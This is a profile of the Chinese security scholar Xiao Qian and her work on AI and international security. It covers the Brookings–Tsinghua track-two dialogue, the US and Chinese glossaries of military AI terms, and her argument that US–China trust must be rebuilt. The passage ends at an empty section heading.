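# Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and her work on AI and international security

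## Her career, her institutes and the international meetings she attends

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a Chinese specialist in international security and a former diplomat who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She writes about how artificial intelligence affects relations between the United States and China, and since 2019 she has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI between experts from the two countries. She is not the Xiao Qian (肖千) who has served as China's ambassador to Australia.

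At Tsinghua, Xiao is Deputy Director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Vice Dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and Dean of the university's Office of International Affairs. According to her official biography, Tsinghua CISS's *XIAO Qian*, she worked from 2003 to 2014 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and in the Chinese embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom, rising from Third Secretary to First Secretary, a middle rank in an embassy. In 2015 she joined the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and did work related to its spokesperson's office.

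A second biography, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, adds that from 2015 she helped set up and run the National Institute for Global Strategy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. There she organised meetings between Chinese and American experts, including a U.S.-China High-level Experts Dialogue. She had been arranging such meetings for some years before she moved to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped build CISS and I-AIIG. She came to AI through diplomacy, and nothing in the career that Tsinghua sets out is technical.

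### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In track one, officials speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. Track two brings together experts from different countries who do not represent their governments, and track 1.5 mixes officials and experts. An expert in a track two meeting can suggest an idea that would look like an offer if it came from a serving official. But nobody there can commit a government to anything, and the ideas matter only if someone passes them on to people in power at home.

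Much of Xiao's work on AI is in track two (unofficial) diplomacy. The main example is the dialogue on AI and national security that CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held since October 2019; Brookings (2025) counted 11 rounds by January 2025. The dialogue is unofficial, but former officials take part on both sides. A former US undersecretary of defense has led the American delegation, and Xiao is one of the former officials on the Chinese side.

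### CISS, I-AIIG and the Chinese state

CISS works on security and foreign policy. It has research projects on the United States and Europe, on Eurasia, on global governance and on AI governance, and it runs student exchanges. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its best-known figure. DW's *How China is playing its geopolitical cards in the Trump era* (2026) introduces the scholar Da Wei as the director of CISS.

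The policy scholar Xue Lan heads I-AIIG, which studies how governments should regulate new technology. The institute recommends rules for China, analyses those of other countries and organises international conferences. In February 2025 it co-hosted the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes.

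*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to describe the ties between such bodies and the government. Policy ideas often reach China's leadership mainly through academics, many of whom advise senior figures directly. Xue Lan, for instance, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The state also influences universities, whose presidents are generally Communist Party officials and whose research priorities stay in line with national goals.

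Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* records nearly 30 participants at the forum, including some from other universities and some from the National Defense University, which belongs to the armed forces. Xiao chaired the opening session, on changes in global security governance.

None of this makes her a government spokesperson. She signs her articles as a scholar and can propose things that Beijing has not adopted. But she often defends Chinese policy, and her support for it is not that of a disinterested outsider. Her writing is more informative when she commits to something specific, such as a proposal or an interpretation of what another government wants.

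### Munich, three years running

Xiao attended the 2024 Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, officials and security experts in Germany, and wrote about it in "Will Technology Make a Safer World?" (*China US Focus Digest v38*, 2024). She reported that AI took up about a fifth of all discussions that year, but that the organisers of many closed-door sessions on technology invited few or no Chinese participants.

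At a panel on transatlantic technology policy, she asked the speakers how they saw China's role in AI governance and whether they would cooperate with China. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission favoured dialogue. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, rejected any cooperation. Kurt Sievers, who ran the Dutch chipmaker NXP, then suggested working with China only on civilian technology. Karp replied that it was naive to think anyone could separate civilian from military technology.

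Karp's reply is difficult for Xiao's position because an army can use a general-purpose AI model as readily as a hospital can. She did not answer it in the essay. She compared the scene with earlier American efforts to turn Europeans against Huawei's 5G equipment, and concluded that walls and sanctions raise the chance of miscalculation. She may be right, but her conclusion doesn't settle which technologies two military rivals could safely share.

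Her judgement of the Munich Security Conference softened between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 she likened its annual report to a doctor who diagnoses an illness but cannot prescribe a remedy, according to China Policy's *PRC expert on the Munich Security Report 2024*. A year later she called the new report sober, balanced and less emotional. China Policy's *Munich Security Report 2025 less criticism than before* notes that Chinese experts were generally milder that year, in line with Beijing's efforts to improve relations with the European Union. The timing of her change in tone fits that diplomatic line, but it does not prove that she was following it, because the report had also changed, with a calmer title and separate chapters on China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

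*Glimpses of 61st Munich Security Conference* (Xiao, 2025) is mostly about the speech in which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European governments, and has only a few lines on AI. Xiao saw the alliance between the US and Europe cracking over defence, trade and values, but noticed that American and European experts still coordinated closely behind the scenes. She ended by advising Beijing that international organisations and charities unhappy with American funding cuts were potential allies.

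AI became central in her March 2026 article, *Munich in the Age of AI* (Xiao, 2026). She argued that Western governments had shifted their focus from AI "safety", meaning technical hazards, to AI "security", meaning threats to the nation. She cited, among other evidence, the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute and of its American counterpart as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She also argued that Europe, which had lined up with Washington on AI in 2024, now wanted its own chips, cloud services and models. Europe's worry about dependence is well documented in the speeches she cites. But the contrast with 2024 is less sharp than she made it, since her own essay from that year described the United States and Europe as "still divided on some key issues", above all on regulation.

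It is unclear whether she attended the 2026 conference itself, but she was in Munich three days before it opened. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI"* (2026) records that she gave opening remarks there on 10 February at a meeting of Chinese and European experts on how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors might misuse advanced AI. CISS held the meeting with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue.

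### Speaker, moderator and organiser

At other meetings she has argued China's case. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 she was part of a group of Chinese scholars led by Fu Ying. *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that the group held a session with French media on 12 February, where Xiao answered the question on technological cooperation. According to the article, she complained that Chinese companies had lost business in Southeast Asia after Washington put them on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. She also said that the United States did not want China to work closely on AI with other countries, and that some Americans hoped to use AI to secure their country's global dominance. The lost business is evidence that the restrictions have side effects in third countries,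 but it is much weaker evidence of the motive behind them.

She put China's case again at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which government delegations from 85 countries attended in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. She sat on a panel about confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as advance notice or a hotline, that make states less likely to misread each other. Tsinghua CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) says she drew on "China's principles and policy positions" to explain how China sees the risks of military AI. She also presented the work of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in the same session, which illustrates how expert and national roles overlap in her work.

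In China she more often hosts meetings. CISS names her as one of the key organisers of Tsinghua's International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance. She also regularly takes part in I-AIIG's forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a large annual trade fair with policy meetings. In 2025 she hosted the launch of four books on the use of AI in finance, government, education and cars (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025).

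On 18 July 2026 she moderated the opening session there and a roundtable on how international organisations and others could coordinate rules for AI. The panel included officials from UNESCO and UNICEF and the American consultant Paul Triolo. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) says that the speakers agreed on the need for regulation, cooperation and trust. It attributes no position to her, as her role was to draw out the other speakers.

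Xiao has not signed the joint warnings about extreme risks from AI that Chinese and Western scientists issue at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the series does not belong on her record. Her colleagues Xue Lan and Fu Ying both signed the 2024 statements from Beijing and Venice, but Xiao is not on the published list of signatories for those meetings or for the first one, near Oxford in 2023. For the 2026 meeting in London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua, but not her.

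### Her defence of China's approach

In early July 2026 Xiao was in Geneva for discussions during two United Nations gatherings, the AI for Good Global Summit and the World Summit on the Information Society, and for several closed-door policy dialogues. She says only that she attended. She opened an article for CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, with what she heard there. The article is her fullest defence of the Chinese approach to governing AI.

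Xiao (2026) begins *China's vision for global AI governance* with the "AI divide" between countries. Following a UN scientific panel, she argues that the divide is increasingly about who can shape the technology, no longer just who can use it, and that developing countries risk having no say.

She then turns to barriers around data and computing power: laws that keep data inside a country, export controls on advanced chips, and limits on access to computing infrastructure. She grants that every country has legitimate security concerns, but argues that too many barriers slow innovation and raise costs. She also worries that national rules are drifting apart, so that companies face conflicting standards and have to prove the same thing several times. She asks for "interoperability", meaning rules that differ but can work together, rather than a single world law.

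Xiao presents China's answer as pursuing development alongside risk control. She cites the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, and she recommends the Shanghai conference as a place to turn principles into practice. For many poorer countries, she writes, better health care, farming and schooling are more urgent than debates about frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Kenya's former foreign minister Raychelle Omamo made much the same point in Munich in 2024, when she asked who could best help her region with infrastructure, training and public health.

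The article endorses every Chinese initiative it names and criticises none. It also recommends a conference where Xiao's own institute runs a forum. Some of her arguments apply equally to China, but she does not apply them. She lists data localisation among the harmful barriers, yet China's Cybersecurity Law has since 2017 required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data inside the country. Nor does she discuss how China deals with dangerous models at home. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that China's new safety association served mainly for international engagement and had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models as a matter of policy.

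A defender could fairly reply that an opinion piece is allowed to be one-sided, and that AI capacity is unequal no matter who points it out. Her article describes the Chinese programmes' plans and meetings, but it doesn't show whether they reduce that inequality. It gives no figures for people trained, computing power shared or standards agreed. She writes that governance succeeds when countries "build institutions capable of implementing" their declarations. The closest example in her article is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was still a proposal when she wrote. Its backers established it in Shanghai that same month.

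## The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and security since 2019

Xiao and other members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue described its history at a public webinar on 10 January 2025. She recalls in the transcript (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*, 2025) that Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing, held a special session on AI in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, about a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October.

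Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while he was at Brookings, explained the American motive. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players, and people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. But the two countries had little trust in each other and hardly discussed the subject. Meserole feared that each would arm itself because it misread what the other was doing. He also believed that useful norms on nuclear weapons had started between two powers and then spread, and he hoped norms on AI could spread the same way.

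Fu Ying launched the project with John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Fu and Allen (2020) gave an early public account of the talks in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, Noema. They described three day-long meetings, the first in Beijing.

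During the pandemic the teams met online, and CISS recorded more than 20 participants at the fifth round in October 2021. Since then they have met in third countries, including Italy, Indonesia and Germany. The 12th round was in Munich in February 2025 and the 13th in Dubai that November. The 14th was in Munich again, on 11 and 12 February 2026, with over 40 participants according to CISS (2026). In June 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still gave the total as 14 rounds.

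The talks have also widened in scope. At first the experts discussed how AI-enabled weapons identify targets and whether the weapons can comply with international law. By the Venice round in October 2024 they were also discussing disinformation, in a session that Xiao moderated (CISS, 2024). At the 13th round, in Dubai, they worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and on threats from non-state actors (CISS, 2025).

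### How the meetings work

The organisers decided at the start to keep the talks private, which Meserole said took the pressure off the participants and helped them to trust one another. Dinners and side conversations also helped, and the personal ties from the early meetings sustained the group while it met online. Brookings also hoped that privacy would help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss military AI directly. Because the talks are private, outsiders cannot check most of what the participants say about them. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists the Chinese team but leaves out a few "important" members who prefer to stay anonymous.

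Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged written memos. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable a system is, they will expect China to deploy it without safeguards, and may decide that the United States has to relax its own safeguards to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo that describes the failures accurately weakens this argument for haste. But it only shows what the experts know, and an army might still deploy a system whose dangers it understands.

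The teams had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they wrote hypothetical scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them to get participants away from their usual talking points. She took care not to reveal whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States, so that the group could discuss, without blaming either side, how an accident with an AI-enabled weapon might lead to war. The Chinese team wrote scenarios too, and Schneider found that the differences between the two teams' scenarios showed what each considered most dangerous.

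At some in-person meetings, the experts also played war games in mixed teams, so the Americans and Chinese had to solve a problem together instead of trying to beat each other. One such problem was how to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI system makes a mistake. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said that almost everyone stressed the need to keep a human in the loop. Schneider said the games also exposed misperceptions and real disagreements. A game cannot reproduce the secrecy and fear of a real crisis, so the players' caution is better evidence of what these experts think than of what their governments would do.

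### Two glossaries of AI terms

The teams also found it hard to know exactly what the other side meant because they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. They formed a working group on terminology, and its glossary is the dialogue's best-known publication. The American and Chinese experts wrote their own definitions and published them separately, so there are two glossaries, although Xu (2025) described them as a shared glossary in the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*.

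The American half came out on 30 August 2024. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more, "loss of control", in January 2026. It says none of the definitions is official (Brookings 2024). Xiao is listed first in the working group that produced the Chinese half, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The group also included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The Chinese side has since published two supplements. The first, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), followed the Munich round of February 2025, where the teams exchanged 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them.

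Accounts differ on how much the teams agreed. By early 2024 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and CISS reported a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao and Zhu (2024) went further in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, writing of "consensus on 25 terms". But Brookings explained that the teams had compared their governments' definitions, not looked for a lowest common denominator. The "consensus" was probably that each team understood how the other used the terms, since the published definitions still differ.

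The table below paraphrases three of them. The Chinese definition of loss of control comes from the second supplement, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which Xiao reviewed before publication.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts if an operator can override it. | An "unacceptable" one is lethal, has no human control during its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that people cannot predict. An "acceptable" one can be highly autonomous, but people can always intervene. |
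| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions and know enough to act lawfully. The weapon is well tested and its operators have proper training. | People confirm the weapon's choices at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system. | An AI system does not pursue the goals that people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |

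The Americans would class a drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it finds as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator can call it off by radio. The Chinese would not class it as an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the operator can stop it. If the two governments banned "autonomous weapons" without agreeing on a definition, the Americans could think the ban covered this drone while the Chinese thought it didn't.

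China's category of unacceptable weapons is very narrow. A weapon must have all five features to qualify, and few armies would want one they could neither stop nor predict. The American definition is much broader, but it isn't a ban either. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Chinese definition of "meaningful human control" is stricter than the American one. The drone would probably fail the Chinese test because nobody confirms each strike, but it could pass the American test if its operator knew enough about the area and the likely targets before launching it. A joint promise to keep weapons under meaningful human control would therefore need more detail to mean the same thing to both armies. CISS also notes that the phrase is not an official Chinese military term.

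The difference over "loss of control" would matter if the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents. If a system pursues the wrong goal but its operators can still switch it off, it fits the Chinese definition but arguably not the American one. The Chinese definition also covers extremists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which the American one does not. The governments would have to agree in advance which of these events to report.

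Xiao defended the AI glossary effort by citing the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, published in 2022. By her account, it took ten years of difficult discussions. She asked why China and the United States couldn't do the same for AI if they could agree on something so sensitive. The precedent supports her claim that rivals can work on definitions together. But the AI glossaries are separate texts by unofficial experts. A joint text by governments, like the nuclear glossary, is the hardest part of what she is asking for and has not yet been produced.

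### Her case for track two

In April 2024, shortly before the first official US–China meeting on AI, Xiao made her fullest argument for unofficial talks, together with Zhu Rongsheng, another CISS researcher. They argued that experts can keep a channel open when diplomats are barely talking, and can study questions that will matter to governments later. They expected the official talks to avoid military AI as too sensitive, which made it more important for experts to discuss it.

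They also wrote that the two institutions passed ideas from the dialogue to officials by inviting official observers to the talks and sending summary reports to government departments. CISS (2025) reported that in September 2025 Xiao and David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, publicly presented its progress in New York to an audience that included representatives of the American, British, Kenyan and Danish governments. These contacts give officials a chance to use the experts' ideas, but don't show that any have done so.

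Edelman answered sceptics of track two in July 2026, after appearing on stage with Xiao at a United Nations conference in Geneva. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and depend on outside experts for ideas. Governments can deny any connection with an idea they dislike. He did not claim that the experts had better access than official negotiators. He said the dialogue depended on mutual interest rather than mutual trust between the governments.

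Ryan Hass of Brookings, who moderates parts of the dialogue, called the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Nearly five years of unofficial talks had not prevented this. But the Biden administration held only one such meeting, while the experts met again a month later in Bali. This record supports Xiao's point about keeping a channel open more than her hope that experts can prepare the way for governments.

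### Her verdict, and how well it holds up

At the webinar Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims. The Chinese side had wanted a channel of communication and better mutual understanding, and she believed the experts had achieved both and built some trust among themselves. But she said tension between the two countries had limited their progress, and that talks became harder as more sanctions came out.

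Some of these claims are easy to confirm. There have been fourteen rounds in a little over six years, or slightly more than two a year, which fits the pace Xiao and Zhu described. The glossaries are evidence of better understanding, and the webinar provided a small example. Hass had the impression that Chinese experts were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Lu did doubt that current methods would lead to it. But Xiao pointed out that Chinese experts argue fiercely about the question among themselves, which would have been useful to know for an American who had assumed there was a single Chinese view.

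Her point about sanctions is harder to assess. The sanctions did not stop the meetings, and she gave no example of a topic or round they had damaged, though they may well have made people more guarded. New sanctions were the only specific obstacle she named, but Schneider named one on the Chinese side. Schneider said the United States had already published policies on military AI and the group was still waiting for China to do the same. Hass then took another question, and none of the Chinese panellists replied to Schneider.

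The glossaries support Schneider. The American half quotes Pentagon directives and strategies at length, while the Chinese half relies more on military reference works, technical standards and academic writing. The main exception, which a Chinese reply could cite, is a working paper on autonomous weapons that Beijing submitted to the United Nations in 2022. It is a policy document and the source of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, but it states a negotiating position and does not explain what the Chinese armed forces require of their own weapons. Without such rules, experts can explain Chinese thinking to Americans but can say much less about Chinese practice.

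All the panellists at the webinar had worked on the project they were judging, and Forrest, whose foundation paid for it, gave one of the opening speeches. Their account may still be accurate, and Xiao was more restrained than Forrest, who said that the teams had achieved something "many thought impossible". But only the participants can really judge whether the project met the aim of building understanding among them. Hass later described progress in the dialogue as "jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. He may be right, but this view of progress makes failure hard to recognise, since any unproductive meeting could come just before an advance.

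Another criticism comes from Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow and member of the Chinese team. He and Xu Yanzi complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun 2024) that foreign policy and military specialists dominate unofficial talks on AI, with too few scientists and people from industry. They argued that scientists could move the talks towards practical matters such as safety tests. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want official delegations to include technical experts for much the same reason.

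The dialogue has some technical members. Of the 17 people CISS named in its team in April 2024, one, Liu Wei, runs a laboratory on human–computer interaction, and the glossary group included a professor of intelligence science, Xie Haibin. CISS (2024) also lists Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic among the speakers in Bali, but he was the company's head of geopolitics and security.

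## Her 2025 argument on military AI, and the nuclear question

In November 2025 four members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published an exchange on how the United States and China could reduce the dangers of military AI. Melanie Sisson, from the American team, proposed a way of analysing those dangers. Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao commented on her proposal, and she replied. Xiao argued in her comment that the two countries have to rebuild some trust before they can do much about military AI together.

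### Sisson's model of a crisis

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI system fails or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. The failure may come from an ordinary error that engineers can find, an error hidden inside a model that nobody fully understands, or a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. The action phase is what the system then does, and the effect phase is the harm to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured country limits the damage, fights back or retaliates.

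In an invented example, country A uses an AI system to warn of incoming missiles. During a solar storm, the system receives a distorted radar signal from one of country B's passenger planes (initiation). The system reports a missile, and an officer with ninety seconds to decide believes the report and fires an interceptor (action). The interceptor destroys the plane and kills 200 people (effect). B assumes that A fired on purpose and sends armed drones to attack the missile battery (response). The drones also use AI to find their targets, so another error could widen the fighting.

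Sisson uses "governance" for measures that make such a crisis less likely, such as better testing of the warning system, and "preparedness" for measures that limit the harm, such as a plan for what A and B do after an accident. She argues that governments can't deal with every possible failure at once, so they first have to agree on how to rank them, and she describes three methods.

One way to rank these events is to multiply each one's probability by its seriousness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plane disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 200 people. That makes 2 expected deaths a year. If a nuclear war started by a false alarm has a 1 in a million chance and would kill ten million people, it ranks first, with 10 expected deaths a year. But if the true chance is 1 in ten million, the figure falls to 1 and the order reverses. Sisson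 acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities.

Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, though they would miss the unforeseen ones. Or they could start with the technology closest to military use. This would put A's warning system ahead of a weapon still in the laboratory, but it depends on forecasts that need constant revision. Sun preferred a mixture, in which governments start with nearly ready systems and keep watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly. Sisson saw no reason to trust any one method more than the others, but she didn't think this uncertainty excused doing nothing.

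### Xiao's argument from the security dilemma

In her part of *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) praised the model but thought that rivalry was preventing serious talks. She described the rivalry as a security dilemma, an idea she took from the American political scientist John Herz. In 1950 Herz described how states that try to make themselves safer can unintentionally make others less safe. Xiao summarised his idea in four elements and matched each to evidence about AI.

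| Element of the security dilemma | Xiao's evidence |
|---|---|
| No authority stands above states to regulate or protect them. | No binding international treaty governs AI, and the major powers regulate it differently. |
| States fear each other because they are unsure of each other's intentions. | China's industrial policy and its Belt and Road investments abroad alarmed Washington. Beijing sees American export controls and investment screening as attempts to contain it. |
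| States compete to protect themselves. | Wars and new technologies have pushed many countries towards protectionism and security-driven policies. |
| Everyone ends up less secure. | The Reagan National Defense Survey and the Munich Security Report 2025 found widespread insecurity, while the world's technology sector has fragmented. |

Her evidence is strongest for the second element. Washington can see an export control on chips as a precaution while Beijing sees it as an attack, and each government may then treat the other's reaction as proof of bad intentions. She made a similar point at the January 2025 webinar, saying that countries easily enter an arms race when they put competition ahead of cooperation.

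But Xiao defines a security dilemma as a tragedy that neither side intends. If Washington wants to hold China back, the harm to China is deliberate, and Beijing would be wrong to trust Washington more. Xiao attributes the suspicion that Washington wants this to "China's perspective" without saying whether she shares it. Her earlier complaint in Paris about Americans who want global dominance suggests that she partly does. Her diagnosis of a security dilemma is most plausible if those Americans do not decide policy.

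The surveys are weaker evidence because they show that people feel insecure, but not that AI rivalry is the cause. Xiao also mentions the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, climate change and terrorism, any of which could explain the same answers.

She also says surprisingly little about weapons. Most of her examples concern trade and technology, and the Chinese policies she names are economic. A 2018 report from her own centre, CISS, would have given her a better example. Its authors, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, warned that AI could help the United States find and track mobile missile launchers, according to the summary in Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. China and Russia might then doubt that enough of their missiles would survive an attack for them to strike back, and might build more dangerous weapons to compensate. Each step could seem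 defensive to the country taking it, which is the problem Herz described. China's actions also belong in this account. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in October 2025 by RSIS, a Singapore research school, put China's stockpile at about 600 nuclear warheads. That was far below the American total of about 3,700, but it was growing faster than any other country's.

Her point about the lack of a binding treaty still holds for autonomous weapons, although governments have since moved towards rules. On 21 November 2026, at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva, they decided to start drafting some. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the conference left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous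 weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They had been discussing these weapons since 2014. In March 2026 their expert group still had not defined them, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese think tank JIIA.

Distrust between China and the United States only partly explains the slow progress in Geneva. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. China has said that banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would require a legal instrument, but it defines these weapons so narrowly that it would give up little under a ban.

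### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao found support for her diagnosis in Sisson's text, but she misread part of it. She wrote that Sisson had observed no method for ranking what to govern, but Sisson had written that there are "many alternative methods" and that states need to agree on one. Xiao was right that Sisson found no accepted way to estimate probabilities, but that problem has little to do with mistrust. Two close allies would also face it because, as Sun pointed out, there isn't enough data on how AI fails in real military situations.

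From the security dilemma Xiao concluded that rebuilding basic mutual trust is "the only viable path forward". She proposed four steps:

- **Reframe the competition.** The two countries would accept some rivalry but stop treating it as a struggle for survival. They could begin with a technical discussion, such as Sisson's ranking of risks.
- **Set red lines.** Each would say which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and then avoid adding to the list. They would cooperate in less sensitive areas and keep official channels open during a crisis.
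- **Work together on AI safety.** They would address the misuse of AI, its malfunctions and its wider effects on society, which are the three groups of risks in the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- **Build capacity through the United Nations.** They would help developing countries to use AI and explore an international body with authority to regulate it.

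The second step contains her most useful idea, because a company or laboratory can plan around a fixed list of forbidden technologies but not around one that keeps growing. But AI keeps changing, which makes a fixed list hard to keep. A model that seems harmless today may later help someone attack a power grid, and no government would promise to ignore that. A workable version might let each side add to its list only after giving notice and explaining why.

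In the hypothetical crisis, an open official channel would help because A could tell B at once that it had made a mistake. Xiao's other steps would help less. Training programmes in developing countries, for example, may be worthwhile but would not stop B's drones.

Kahl, who has led the American team, saw a different obstacle, which he called a "double-distinguishability problem". Civilian and military networks can contain the same AI software, such as a tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Even among military equipment, an outsider can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Satellite photographs can help count missile silos, but they do not reveal a drone's software. Inspectors would have to look inside the system, and what they learned could help their own country spy on it or defeat it.

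This problem would remain even if both governments were sincere. If they promised to keep AI out of a certain type of missile and both kept the promise, neither could prove it without exposing secrets, and each would still have to plan for the chance that the other was cheating. Xiao could reply that countries that trust each other need less proof. This is true of close allies, but it is a lot to expect from two armies that prepare for a possible war with each other.

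Kahl therefore suggested limited measures that don't depend on full inspection. Each country would notify the other before military exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. The two would also exchange their principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not the code. He also proposed standard procedures for communicating when an AI system does something unintended, which would give A and B an agreed way to talk after the plane went down. Xiao made a proposal of this kind in 2026. Notice of exercises is the easiest measure to check, because the other side can often see whether an exercise took place. Testing procedures could look thorough on paper even if the army ignored them.

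Kahl also recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. This history counts against Xiao's use of "only", since the two enemies reached agreements without first becoming friends. But her position is softer than that word suggests, because she asks for "basic" trust and recommends gradual steps, and small agreements could build that trust.

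In her closing reply, Sisson accepted that her model leaves out the technical details and the politics. She had wanted to move beyond discussions that were either too technical for policymakers or too vague to guide them. She meant the model to help people from both countries prepare for a time when politics might be less rigid. She did not say that trust must come first, and on that point her approach is more practical than Xiao's, because experts can compare risks while their governments are still hostile.

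### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Xiao's best example of agreement between rivals is Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's affirmation, at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, of the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

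Xiao called the statement a "valuable precedent" because it showed that countries can agree on existential matters despite security concerns. She has a good case, but the precedent also counts against her view that trust has to come first, since the presidents agreed to the statement during the rivalry she describes.

In the Brookings transcript of the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said that the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches before the presidents endorsed the principle, and that he was proud to see them do so. Jacquelyn Schneider recalled that even the group's first hypothetical scenarios had included AI and nuclear use. Forrest went further and credited the glossary.

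The order of events doesn't prove that the experts influenced the presidents. Existing policy is a simpler explanation for the American side. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely on the Chinese side, but neither Kahl nor Forrest gave evidence of that.

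### What the statement leaves open

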